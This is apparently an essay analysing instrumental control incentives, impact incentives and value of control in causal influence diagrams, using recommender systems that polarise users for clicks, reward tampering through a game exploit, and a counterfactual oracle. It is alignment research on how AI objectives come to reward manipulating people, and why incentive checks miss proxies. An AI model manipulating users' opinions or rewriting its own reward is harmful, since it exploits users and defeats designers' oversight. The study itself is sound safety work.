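Since 7 differs from 5, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, even though the recommender does not change it. Polarising her would gain the recommender two clicks, but showing the posts that do so would lose it three. If the designers made polarising posts more attractive, so that showing them lost only one click, the recommender would start to polarise her.

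Carey sometimes describes the incentive in ways that don't fit this case. Comparing it with intention, he writes that switching to the alternative value of X decreases the agent's performance, and elsewhere he describes the incentive as present where an agent can influence a variable and so increase expected utility. But the recommender above would perform better after the switch, and its actual decision gains nothing through the user's opinion. Carey's formal definition uses "≠", as the 2020 definition does, so the effect on utility can go in either direction. Carey and colleagues' explanation also allows both directions, since they speak of benefiting from control over X or of losing utility when that control is lost. An analyst who finds an incentive therefore can't infer that the agent will change the variable.

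Replacing "differs" with "falls" wouldn't quite make that inference valid. With U = 5 − 2·O, the recommender shows neutral posts because a polarised user clicks less. U_{O_1} is 3, down from 5, so there would be an incentive even under the narrower definition, yet the recommender does nothing to move the user away from a moderate opinion. The narrower definition would guarantee that the agent is better off with the value of X it actually produces than with the one it would have produced under d.

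An optimal agent can gain from the switch only if its decision also affects utility by a route other than X. If the decision affects utility only through X, then U_{X_d} equals U_d, and no alternative decision can beat an optimal one on average. In the example, the three clicks also reduce utility directly.

Because differences can go in either direction, they can cancel across contexts. Suppose half of the users have the click function 5 + 2·O − 3·D and the other half have 5 − 2·O, and the recommender sees which kind of user it has. It shows neutral posts to both kinds and always gets 5 clicks. Polarising the opinion alone would raise clicks to 7 for one kind of user and lower them to 3 for the other. The average over all users would still be 5, even though there is an incentive in both contexts, so the definition has to be applied to one context at a time.

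If we hide the user's type from the recommender, neutral posts remain the best choice, with 5 clicks against an average of 3.5 for polarising ones. But the recommender now has one context instead of two, and the average of U_{O_1} in that context is 5, so the incentive disappears. An instrumental control incentive can therefore depend on what an agent observes even when the observation doesn't change what the agent does.

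### Two copies of the decision

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain what U_{X_d} measures by imagining an environment with two copies of the agent's decision. One copy influences the environment only via X, and the other influences it in all other ways. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In this environment, a recommender could give a user the opinion that comes from polarising posts while showing her neutral ones, which a real recommender can't do. They explain that simply giving the agent full control of X would lead back to the older concept of value of control.

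In the model with U = 5 + 2·O − 3·D, where neutral posts were best, let A be the copy that acts through opinion and B the other copy:

O = A

U = 5 + 2·O − 3·B

The recommender's actual decision is neutral, so both copies start at 0 and utility is 5. Changing A to 1 while B stays at 0 raises utility to 7, the value of U_{O_1}. In the original three-variable recommender, both copies start at 1, and changing A to 0 lowers utility from 8 to 4.

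The copies are only for calculation, and the agent cannot choose them separately. If the original recommender could, it would set A = 1 and B = 0 and collect 9 clicks by showing neutral posts to a polarised user. To apply the definition, we instead keep B at whatever an optimal policy for the ordinary problem prescribes and check whether changing A changes utility.

Whether A affects utility depends on the value of B. With the click function 5 + D·O − D, separating the copies gives U = 5 + B·A − B. If B is 1, changing A changes the number of clicks, but if B is 0, it has no effect. When several policies are optimal, the definition requires that A affect utility under each of them.

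In some models one also has to duplicate other variables. Recall the model with partisan groups, in which O = D, G = O + D and U = 5 + 4·O − D + 2·G. To find the effect via groups, A has to reach G both directly and through the user's opinion, but must not change how her opinion affects her clicks. This requires two versions of the opinion, one set by A that affects only the groups, and one set by B that affects only the clicks. With A = 0 and B = 1, she joins no groups but otherwise clicks as a polarised user, and

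U = 5 + 4·1 − 1 + 2·0 = 8

which is the value of U_{G_0} that the nested counterfactual gives. Carey draws such calculations as a twin graph, a diagram with one set of variables for what actually happens and another for what would happen under d.

### Why utility itself qualifies

X can be any variable in the 2020 definition, including a utility. If X is U, the copy of the decision that acts via X has the whole effect of the decision on utility, and

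U_{U_d} = U_d

because setting utility to the value it would have under d gives the value it would have under d. The original recommender gets 8 clicks and would get 5 from neutral posts, so there is an instrumental control incentive on clicks. When there is a single utility variable, such an incentive exists in any context where some decision is worse than the best one.

"Instrumental" is an awkward word for utility, which the agent seeks for its own sake. It better suits variables such as the user's opinion. But the papers do include utility. In Carey and colleagues' lecture example, both attendance and test performance carry a control incentive, and test performance is the lecturer's utility. Carey likewise lists clicks among the variables in the recommender that can have an instrumental control incentive.

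Taken literally, the 2020 definition also applies to the decision itself. Setting D to d replaces the decision, so U_{D_d} equals U_d, and D meets the definition whenever the choice affects utility. Carey avoids this result by assuming in his proof that the variables in question are not decisions.

### Incentives on several variables at once

Carey's version, with a set of variables W, uses the same inequality with all the variables in W responding to d together. This can give a different answer from testing them one by one. Suppose polarising posts affect a user's opinions on taxes, T, and on immigration, M:

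T = D and M = D

U = 5 + 3·max(T, M)

The user clicks three more times if she is polarised on taxes, immigration or both. The recommender polarises her on both and gets 8 clicks. If her opinion on taxes alone returned to moderate, her opinion on immigration would still produce the extra clicks, so U_{T_0} would be 8. The same is true of immigration, so there is no incentive on either opinion alone. But if both returned to moderate, utility would fall to 5, so there is an incentive on the pair.

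This matters when a modeller decides how finely to describe the world. If a single variable represents the user's opinions, the recommender has an obvious incentive on it. If the modeller splits that variable into two topics and checks each separately, they will find no incentive on either, even though the recommender and its users have not changed.

The reverse can also happen. Let U = 5 + 2·T − 2·M + D, where being polarised on taxes adds two clicks, being polarised on immigration loses two, and polarising posts gain one directly. Polarising posts are optimal and get 6 clicks. Returning only the opinion on taxes to moderate gives 4, and returning only the opinion on immigration gives 8, so there is an incentive on each opinion. Returning both gives 6 again, so there is no incentive on the pair. A safety check on several sensitive variables therefore has to consider them both separately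 and together.

### The path condition

So far, finding the answer has required the functions and some arithmetic, but a modeller often knows only the diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision can have a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. A directed path follows the arrows from cause to effect. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the same condition, saying that X must lie on such a path or at its end, where the utility is.

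Mr Jones decides whether to turn on his sprinkler and wants green grass. The weather affects the grass, but no path leads from the sprinkler to the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on the weather. He can have one on the grass. In the lecture example, student illness affects attendance and therefore test results, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill. Her decision also doesn't affect the reviews of her latest paper, and those reviews don't affect test results. Attendance meets the condition because it lies between the decision and the results.

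An incentive requires a directed path from D through X to a utility. If there is no such path, then either no directed path runs from D to X or none runs from X to a utility, because two such paths would join to make one. If no path runs from D to X, changing the decision can't change X, so X_d equals X in every setting of the random inputs. If no path runs from X to a utility, replacing X with X_d can't change any utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U in every setting, so their averages are equal whatever the context and the alternative decision, and there is no incentive.

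This argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, and Carey's proof explicitly covers any policy. Without a path, even a badly trained agent can't gain or lose utility by influencing X, though it may still change X as a side effect if X is downstream of its decision. The result also holds when several policies are optimal. In the model where only some of the optimal policies relied on the user's opinion, the diagram had a path through that opinion, and removing the path would have ruled out such reliance under all of them.

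The other half of the theorem is that every diagram with a path has some set of functions that produces an incentive. Carey proves this by constructing such a set. The decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If X instead responded as if the decision were 0, X and every variable after it on the path would be 0, including utility, so the two sides of the inequality are 0 and 1. A stricter condition on the diagram alone would therefore miss some incentives.

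This construction has only one optimal policy, so it works under both readings of the unspecified d. The argument about missing paths also works under both, because U_{X_d} equals U for every d in that case. The theorem is therefore true under either reading, so we can't infer from its proof which reading of the 2021 definition is the intended one.

A path from D through X to U shows that an incentive is possible, but the functions determine whether it exists. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, an overview of this research, describes an instrumental control incentive as what the agent is "both interested and able to control". Ability corresponds to the path from D to X, and interest to the path from X to U. But an agent can have ability only in some cases and interest only in others. In the earlier model, posts swayed only unsettled users, and a polarised opinion added clicks only for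 settled ones. U_{O_1} was therefore 5 for every user, the same as actual clicks under the optimal neutral posts. That model has no instrumental control incentive, although its diagram has arrows from posts to opinion and from opinion to clicks.

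## Influence as a means and influence as a side effect

A recommender can change a user without gaining anything from the change. Suppose polarising posts also keep the user awake, and let H be her hours of sleep:

H = 8 − 2·D

The click function is still 5 + 4·O − D, so the recommender polarises and she sleeps six hours (H) instead of the eight she would sleep under neutral posts (H_0). Clicks don't depend on sleep, so if she slept eight hours and everything else stayed the same, the recommender would still get 8 clicks. U_{H_0} therefore equals U, and there is no instrumental control incentive on her sleep.

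Comparing X_d with X shows whether the decision can change X, and comparing U_{X_d} with U shows whether that change matters to the agent. The lost sleep is a side effect, a change the decision makes to a variable without contributing to the agent's utility through that variable. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition excludes side effects even when every optimal policy produces them. They chose the word "instrumental" because control of X is a tool for achieving utility. The name used in 2020, "control incentive", made it easier to think that an agent without the incentive would not change the variable.

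A variable can lie on a path from a decision to utility and still change only as a side effect. For example, suppose the number of clicks is 5 + 3·max(D, O), where D is the decision and O is the user's opinion. Polarising posts then attract the extra clicks by themselves, so any change they cause in opinion is a side effect.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Designers can try to remove a recommender's incentive to influence a user's opinions. Carey and colleagues observe that this incentive depends on posts influencing her opinions and on her opinions influencing the objective. Designers can do little about how posts influence opinions, but they choose the objective. Carey and colleagues therefore propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for her actual clicks.

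For a user who starts out moderate, the original click function gives a predicted 5 + 4·0 − D clicks, or 5 − D. Neutral posts now earn a reward of 5 and polarising posts earn 4, so the recommender shows neutral posts and the user stays moderate, as the designers of the redesign wanted.

It doesn't always work this way. Consider another user who likes polarising posts slightly more than neutral ones, even before they affect her opinion. Her click function is 5 + 4·O + D, and the reward predicted from her original opinion is

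R = 5 + D

Polarising posts earn 6 and neutral posts earn 5, so polarising is still optimal. Since O = D, she still becomes polarised. If we return only her opinion to moderate, the reward is

R_{O_0} = 5 + 1 = 6

which is what the recommender earns anyway. There is no instrumental control incentive on her opinion, although the recommender changes it. There is still one on the predicted clicks themselves, which would fall to 5 under neutral posts. As Everitt and colleagues point out, that remaining incentive is what keeps the recommender delivering posts that users want.

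Carey accepts that a recommender can change a user's preferences as a side effect, for example when the videos the user would have clicked on before the change are also persuasive. If every available post changes opinions, no choice of reward will prevent this.

The redesign would still change what the recommender does if it had other options. Suppose the platform attaches a warning label that stops polarising posts from changing opinions, and the recommender can remove the label. A recommender rewarded for actual clicks, 5 + 4·O + D, would get 6 with the label and 10 without it, so it would remove the label. The redesigned recommender would get 6 either way, so it would gain nothing by removing the label.

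The redesign can also change which posts the recommender picks in a series. Suppose it chooses five posts, which a user sees in order until she doesn't click the link to the next one. She follows a link to a post about cats with probability 0.5. She follows the first link to a post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes her a panda enthusiast who follows every later panda link.

| Series of posts | Expected clicks | Clicks predicted from her original interests |
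|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

With pandas, she follows either none of the links or all five, so the average is 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. The prediction from her original interests gives each panda link a probability of 0.4, so the expected total is only 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66. A recommender that maximises actual clicks therefore shows pandas, while the redesigned one shows cats, which gets about half as many clicks but doesn't change her interests. If the first panda link had a probability of 0.6, the predicted total would be 1.38, and the redesigned recommender would also show pandas and turn her into an enthusiast as a side effect.

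The result can also be described in terms of direct and indirect incentives. Cutting the path from her interests to the reward eliminates the direct incentive to change them, but an indirect incentive can remain through other paths, such as the initial appeal of the panda posts. In these terms, it is safer to say that the redesign suppresses the incentive than that it removes it. The indirect incentive is not an instrumental control incentive, because the reward would be the same if her interests didn't change.

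Carey's 2024 draft changes the reward to the clicks that the user would make on the recommender's posts if she held the opinions she would have after viewing inert posts, which don't change her preferences. The two versions can differ when opinions change for other reasons. For example, if a friend will polarise the user whatever she reads, her original opinion is 0 but her opinion after inert posts is 1. The earlier version rewards posts that suit her original opinion, while the later one rewards posts that suit the opinion she would have reached without the recommender's influence.

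### When opinion and reward move together

The redesign depends on a prediction of how a user would respond to polarising posts if her opinion stayed moderate. In the original three-variable model, no such user exists. The click records contain only moderate users who read neutral posts and clicked 5 times, and polarised users who read polarising posts and clicked 8 times. Two formulas fit these records equally well:

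predicted clicks = 5 + 4·O − D

predicted clicks = 5 + 3·D

The formulas give different predictions for a moderate user who reads polarising posts. The correct one, 5 + 4·O − D, gives 4, so a recommender that uses it with opinion fixed at moderate will show neutral posts. The formula 5 + 3·D gives 8. Fixing the opinion doesn't change this prediction because the formula doesn't contain O, so a recommender that uses it will polarise the user exactly as it did before the redesign.

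Other variables can stand in for opinion in the same way. Suppose polarising posts also teach the user a party's slogans. Anyone in the records who knows the slogans is then also polarised, and a predictor could attribute the extra clicks to the slogans. The prediction would then stay at 8 if her opinion were held fixed but she still learned the slogans. If neutral posts taught the same slogans, she would know them equally well under both decisions, so her knowledge of them couldn't stand in for her opinion.

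More varied records would help only if the additional users resemble the rest. Users with settled moderate views can read polarising posts without changing their minds, so their records supply the missing combination of polarising posts and moderate views. But they may click differently from other users. Suppose they find such posts funny and click 6 times, whereas other users would click 4 times if their opinions somehow stayed moderate. A predictor that learned from the settled users would predict 6 clicks from everyone, more than the 5 from neutral posts. The redesigned recommender would then polarise the users whose opinions are not settled.

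Carey and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a "proxy" for it, because an incentive on the proxy can systematically produce the same decisions. To keep the effects of changed opinions out of the click prediction, they suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Everitt and colleagues similarly suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it on its own.

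These remedies have limits. Responses to successive posts are not independent, as the panda enthusiast illustrates. Showing one post per user produces much less data, and it only works if the user decides whether to click before the post influences her. A headline that persuades at a glance would already have changed the opinion that the predictor is supposed to hold fixed. Designers might combine the click histories of many users to estimate each person's original opinion, but those histories include responses to earlier recommendations.

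Applying the definition doesn't reveal that the prediction is faulty. With R = 5 + 3·D, the reward depends only on the posts. The recommender polarises and earns 8, and R_{O_0} is also 8, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. But the prediction of 8 was based on clicks from people who clicked more because polarising posts had changed their opinions.

Carey describes a similar difficulty with Q-learning, in which a system estimates each action's expected reward and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment can have an instrumental control incentive. If we treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, that component's influence on the future state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both models, and Carey notes that a harmful side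 effect in the second may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

A Q-learning version of the original recommender would estimate 5 clicks for neutral posts and 8 for polarising ones, matching the formula 5 + 3·D. If the platform then added its warning labels and the system updated its estimates from new records, the estimates would become 4 clicks for labelled polarising posts and 8 for unlabelled ones, so the system would learn to remove the labels. Although the component that picks the highest estimate has no incentive on opinion, the system as a whole acts as it would if it were trying to polarise users.

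Everitt and colleagues and Carey concede that the incentive doesn't cover side effects. This is an important limitation because influence through a proxy can be as systematic as deliberate manipulation, even though the term "side effect" suggests an accident. The definition is still correct as a test of whether the modelled utility depends on the agent's influence through X. But a designer who finds no incentive can't conclude that X is safe, or even that the agent will choose differently from one that manipulates X on purpose.

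### Impact incentives

Carey's draft adds the impact incentive to cover influence on a variable whether or not it serves utility. The modeller chooses a baseline policy π′, a distance function δ and a threshold c above zero. Let W^π(ε) be the value of the variables W when the agent follows policy π and the random inputs are ε. There is an impact incentive on W, relative to the baseline, if every optimal policy π satisfies

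E[δ(W^π(ε), W^π′(ε))] > c for some ε

Both policies face the same random inputs.

The formula contains both an average and "some ε", so it can be read in two ways. It may require the average distance to exceed c, or it may require the distance to exceed c for at least one setting of the random inputs. If polarising posts sway three users in four, the average distance from a neutral baseline is ¾, while the distance for an individual user is either 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.9, there would then be an impact incentive only on the second reading. The printed definition also restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision, which no policy can change. Carey's theorem about impact incentives requires a variable in W to be downstream, so the restriction must be a mistake.

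For the redesigned recommender with R = 5 + D, suppose the baseline is to always show neutral posts, distance is the absolute difference, and the threshold c is ½. The optimal policy polarises the user, so her opinion is 1 instead of 0 under the baseline. This distance of 1 exceeds c, so there is an impact incentive on her opinion. Both readings give this result because every user responds in the same way.

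With the same baseline, distance and threshold, four reward functions produce every combination of the two incentives:

| Reward (with O = D) | Optimal posts | Reward earned | Reward if opinion alone responded to the other posts | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Impact incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4·O − D | polarising | 8 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 + D | polarising | 6 | 6 | no | yes |
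| 5 + 2·O − 3·D | neutral | 5 | 7 | yes | no |
| 5 − D | neutral | 5 | 5 | no | no |

An analyst who checked only for impact incentives couldn't distinguish a recommender with utility 5 + 4·O − D from one with utility 5 + D. Both polarise the user, but only the first would gain by removing a warning label that protected her opinion. An analyst who checked only for instrumental control incentives couldn't distinguish 5 + D from 5 − D, although only the second leaves her moderate. Checking for both shows whether an optimal agent will move the variable away from the baseline and whether its utility depends on its influence over that variable.

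The two checks still can't identify a faulty prediction. The rewards 5 + D and 5 + 3·D both create an impact incentive on opinion and no instrumental control incentive, even though 5 + 3·D came from mistaking the effect of opinion for the effect of the posts. To tell a proxy from a genuine liking for polarising posts, the designer has to investigate how the predictor learned its numbers.

Carey describes an impact incentive as covering influence whether it is instrumental or a side effect. At least for variables other than decisions and utilities, a diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable also allows an impact incentive on it. Carey proves that a diagram with one decision can have an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility are both downstream of the decision. A directed path from the decision through X to a utility satisfies this condition, but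 so do two separate branches, such as the arrows from posts to sleep and from posts to clicks.

In particular models, the two incentives can differ. With the reward 5 + 2·O − 3·D, there is an instrumental control incentive but no impact incentive, because the optimal policy and the baseline both show neutral posts. A baseline that always polarises would produce an impact incentive. But no baseline would produce one in the earlier model where the user clicks only on posts she agrees with and takes her opinions from the posts. Every policy is optimal in that model, so the baseline is too, and its distance from itself is zero. Yet the model has an instrumental control incentive on opinion if the alternative decision may depend on the policy.

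The same reasoning proves part of Carey's theorem. There can be no impact incentive if no utility is downstream of the decision, because every policy is then optimal, including the baseline. There can also be none if X is not downstream of the decision, because X then takes the same value under every policy. When X and a utility are both downstream, Carey again uses a model in which variables copy the decision, with a baseline policy that chooses 0 instead of the optimal 1.

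### Choosing a baseline

Whether a system has an impact incentive also depends on which policy the modeller treats as normal. The recommender with R = 5 + D leaves its user polarised. It has an impact incentive on opinion relative to a policy of showing neutral posts, but not relative to a policy of always polarising. If every post in the model polarises users, their opinions are the same under every policy, so neither kind of incentive appears. To represent that harm, the modeller has to add an option such as showing no posts.

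Researchers face a similar choice with impact measures, which penalise an AI system for moving the world away from a baseline. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo discusses a popular baseline called stepwise inaction, which compares the effect of each action with that of doing nothing at that step. This baseline gives the system no incentive to interfere with other processes in its environment or to offset the effects of its own actions. However, it ignores delayed impacts and gives the system no reason to offset unwanted ones once they are under way.

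Penalising impact can also create an instrumental control incentive, as Carey points out. Take the reward 5 + D and subtract two for any move away from the opinion that neutral posts would produce:

R = 5 + D − 2·O

Neutral posts now earn 5 and polarising posts earn 4, so the recommender leaves the user moderate and the impact incentive relative to neutral posts disappears. But if her opinion alone became polarised, the reward would fall from 5 to 3. Her opinion now has an instrumental control incentive that it didn't have under 5 + D, because keeping it at the baseline earns a higher reward.

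Whether that is desirable depends on what the designers are worried about. If political content creators are drawing users towards extremism, Carey suggests that designers may want the recommender to suppress their content, and an impact measure gives it an incentive to do so. If users are discovering new interests for themselves, the same penalty would reward the recommender for hindering them. A path-specific objective, such as one that predicts clicks from users' original opinions, gives the recommender no incentive to prevent users from changing, but also none to protect them from influences that the designers consider harmful.

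## How it differs from value of control

Value of control is an older concept that decision analysts use to ask which variables matter to an agent. It is the most that the agent should pay a hypothetical wizard to let it decide how one variable behaves (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010, *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*). Everitt et al. (2021) call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. That description fits diagrams, but in a particular model a variable can have either one without the other.

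### Replacing the function that determines X

An agent with control over X may replace the structural function of X with any function g that takes the same inputs. This replacement is called a soft intervention. The intervention do(X = x) is the special case in which g always returns x.

If U_g is utility after the replacement, then

value of control of X = max over π and g of E_π[U_g] − max over π of E_π[U]

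The term before the minus sign is the best the agent could do if it chose both g and its policy π, and the term after it is the best the agent can do now. The difference can't be negative, because the agent could always keep the old function.

In the original recommender, with O = D and U = 5 + 4·O − D, polarising posts give the highest attainable utility, 8 clicks. If the recommender could also choose how the user's opinion is determined, it would keep her polarised whatever she read and show her neutral posts, which she likes slightly more. That would yield 9 clicks, so the value of control of her opinion is 1.

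Choosing a function gives the agent more freedom than choosing a value. For example, a taxpayer who can set the tax rate chooses a bill for every possible income, rather than a single amount. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the difference with a firm that sees a sales forecast before deciding how much to stock. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing to the firm, because the forecast then carries no information about real demand. But the firm would pay for a forecast that follows demand more closely, and it can get one by replacing the function that determines the forecast.

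The wizard must also affect X directly and everything else only through X. Shachter and Heckerman recall the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The value of control of wealth is the value of what he thought he was getting, which was wealth without the death.

### The intervention incentive of 2019

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used value of control to analyse AI systems in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They defined an intervention incentive on X as a positive value of control for X, and proved which diagrams allow such an incentive.

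A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that this definition counts events the agent has no way to bring about. Their example is a chess program, which would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games with its best play. A resignation would make the win certain, so control over it is worth 0.4 of a win. This is true even if no move the program could make would cause the opponent to resign, so the incentive tells us nothing about which move it will choose. ("Always" is a slight exaggeration, because a program that is already certain to win would gain nothing from a resignation.)

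Everitt and colleagues partly anticipated the objection in the 2019 paper, where they remark that we may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. They avoided the name "control incentive" because they wanted an incentive to control something to predict behaviour, and so to apply only to variables the agent can influence. They chose "intervention" because it suggests a change from outside the model. Carey and colleagues then used "control incentive" for a concept that is restricted to variables the agent can influence.

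### Four combinations

The models and derivations below are worked out here, except where a source is named. In the simplest one, the decision D is 0 or 1, and X follows it with probability 0.8 and is otherwise 0. Utility is X itself:

X = D with probability 0.8, and 0 otherwise

U = X

The best decision is D = 1, which yields an average utility of 0.8. If X alone responded to D = 0, utility would be 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X. If the agent could replace the function for X, it would make X equal to 1 every time and get a utility of 1, so X also has a positive value of control, equal to 0.2.

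Now suppose X always matches the decision (X = D), and U = X. The agent chooses D = 1 and gets 1. The incentive remains, because utility would fall to 0 if X responded as if D were 0. But the value of control is zero, because the agent already controls X completely and no other function for X can yield more than 1.

More generally, let X follow the decision with probability q. The agent's expected utility is then q, all of which depends on its influence over X. The value of control is 1 − q, the utility the agent could still gain. As q rises, more of the agent's utility depends on its influence over X, while the value of control falls.

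Conversely, X can have value of control without an instrumental control incentive, even when the agent influences X. Suppose a gardener's heater can keep a greenhouse at only 3 or 5 degrees, and her seedlings need at least 10. Utility is 1 if they grow and 0 if they don't. Both settings yield 0, so her choice between them can't change utility through the temperature, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the temperature. If she could set the temperature to 10 degrees, utility would rise to 1, so the value of control is 1.

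A variable can also have value of control without an instrumental control incentive because the agent has no influence over it at all. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived before he decides whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. They say he may value control over the weather, the grass and the forecast, which he would like to be more accurate. Control over the newspaper would be worth nothing to him.

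Suppose that rain and sun are equally likely, the forecast is right 80% of the time whether it rains or not, and the newspaper's arrival is independent of the weather. The grass is green if exactly one of the rain and the sprinkler waters it. It dries out if neither does and is waterlogged if both do. Utility is 1 for green grass and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to water when the forecast is sunny, which gives an expected utility of 0.8.

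| Variable | Best expected utility with control over it | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| Forecast | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| Grass | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| Newspaper's arrival | 0.8 | 0 | no |

If Mr Jones controlled the weather, he could make every day sunny and always water. If he controlled the forecast, he could make it match the weather, but fixing it at "sunny" would reduce his utility to 0.5 because he would have to guess the weather. He has no instrumental control incentive on either variable, since the sprinkler affects neither.

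The grass does respond to the sprinkler. When the forecast is sunny, he waters, and the grass is green with probability 0.8. If the grass alone responded as though he had left the sprinkler off, that probability would be 0.2.

The newspaper has neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. If it arrived every day or never, Mr Jones would still do best by following the forecast. A soft intervention can't make it arrive only on rainy days, because it can't add the weather as an input to the newspaper's function. If it could, the newspaper would be a perfect forecast, worth 0.2.

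| | Positive value of control | Zero value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | X follows D with probability 0.8, U = X | X = D, U = X |
| No instrumental control incentive | the weather for Mr Jones, the gardener's greenhouse | the newspaper's arrival |

### In what sense it is a refinement

The claim that the incentive refines value of control is correct for diagrams. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows positive value of control for X if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility after certain arrows into the decision are deleted. These arrows come from observations that an optimal policy can ignore, whatever the functions are. In the lawn diagram, the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler is deleted, which removes the only path from the newspaper to the grass.

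An instrumental control incentive needs a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The diagram has no loops, so the part of the path after X can't return to the decision, and the deletions leave it intact. Any diagram that allows an incentive on a variable other than the decision therefore also allows positive value of control for that variable. The reverse is false, as the weather example shows. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in the recommender's diagram for the user's original opinions and the system's model of them. Controlling either could be valuable, but the posts don't affect them.

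The claim fails in the model with X = D and U = X, which has an incentive but no value of control. This model is a simplified version of the one that Carey and colleagues use to prove that every diagram with a suitable path can have an incentive. In both models, the agent already gets the highest utility that any function for X would allow.

Everitt and colleagues introduce the incentive by asking whether an agent would use its decision to control X. They divide this question into whether X is useful to control, which they identify with value of control, and whether the decision can change X. In a particular model, meeting both conditions is neither necessary nor sufficient for an incentive as defined. There is no incentive in the gardener's greenhouse, although control over its temperature is valuable and the heater changes it. The model with X = D and U = X has an incentive but no value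 of control.

Suppose that, in a given model, the agent observes nothing and its decision affects X only directly. If some alternative d would raise average utility by acting through X alone, the value of control must be positive. The agent could keep its policy and replace the function for X with one that always behaves as if the decision were d. Its utility would then be U_{X_d}, which is higher on average than its current utility. In such a model, an incentive can exist with zero value of control only if no alternative would raise average utility through X.

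### A gain from new power and a change through existing influence

The two concepts also measure different amounts. Suppose the recommender's click function is U = 5 + k·O − D, with O = D as before. The table compares the value of control with the change in clicks if only the opinion responded to the posts that the recommender doesn't show.

| k | Optimal posts | Clicks now | Change if opinion alone responded to the other posts | Value of control |
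|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | neutral | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | neutral | 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | polarising | 8 | −4 | 1 |
| 100 | polarising | 104 | −100 | 1 |

At k = 100, nearly all the clicks depend on the user being polarised, but direct control over her opinion would gain the recommender at most one click, because it can already polarise her with posts while losing only one click. A designer who ranked variables by value of control would place her opinion no higher at k = 100 than at k = 4, even though 25 times as many clicks depend on it.

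At k = 4 and k = 100, the extra click comes entirely from a change of policy. If the recommender kept showing polarising posts, the wizard could not increase its clicks, because the user is already polarised. The recommender gains the click by switching to neutral posts and letting the wizard control her opinion. The formula for value of control allows this switch because the policy and the new function are chosen together. Under the definition of an instrumental control incentive, the agent's optimal policy stays fixed and only X's response changes.

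Value of control can also include the benefit of information, because it lets the agent choose a new policy. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues distinguished incentives for direct control, such as Mr Jones's interest in the weather, from incentives for information, such as his interest in a better forecast. In a model with one decision, an instrumental control incentive can't be about information for that decision, because X has to be downstream of the decision and so the agent can't observe it before choosing.

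Value of control has some practical advantages. It is a single number that is the same for every optimal policy, so ties need no special treatment, whereas the change in U_{X_d} depends on the alternative decision and can depend on the policy. Neither kind of diagram analysis gives an amount, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram results can't compare the strengths of different incentives.

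### Variables the agent can't reach yet

The chess objection seems right to me when the goal is to predict what an agent will do. But value of control is still useful for deciding what to protect, because a model may omit ways the agent can affect the world. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. An agent rewarded for its score could in principle use such a sequence to rewrite its own reward, although a diagram of the game as designed would have no arrow from the moves to the reward function.

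The concept has been applied to a system that answers questions and earns a reward for being right. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. The system therefore has a reason to influence the company and a way to do it. Stuart Armstrong's proposed counterfactual oracle separates the two by tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

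Suppose the company survives with probability 0.7 unless somebody interferes. On tails, the best answer is that it will survive, which earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Control over the company's fate would raise this to 1, so it is worth 0.6. But nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the company, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the company's fate. On heads, the answer can affect the company, but the reward is fixed, so there is neither an instrumental control incentive nor any value of control.

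Value of control identifies what could go wrong if the separation failed. If someone leaked the unread answers to investors, the system could gain reward by influencing the company, and the incentive could appear. The redesigned recommender has a similar weak point. Let M be the opinion that the click predictor attributes to the user, so that the reward is

R = 5 + 4·M − D

For a moderate user, M is 0, and the recommender shows neutral posts and earns 5. The posts don't affect M, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. But the recommender would earn 9 if it could set M to 1, so the value of control is 4. This gives the designers a reason to make sure the recommender can't alter the predictor.

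## Compared with definitions of intention

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even if its effect on that variable is not a reason for its choice. For example, the recommender with the click function 5 + 2·O − 3·D has an incentive on the user's opinion, but it shows neutral posts and leaves her moderate. To explain why an agent chose one action over another, we need to know what it intended. Three papers define intention in causal models much like the ones used here, so we can apply their definitions to the same recommenders.

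### Removing a variable from the diagram

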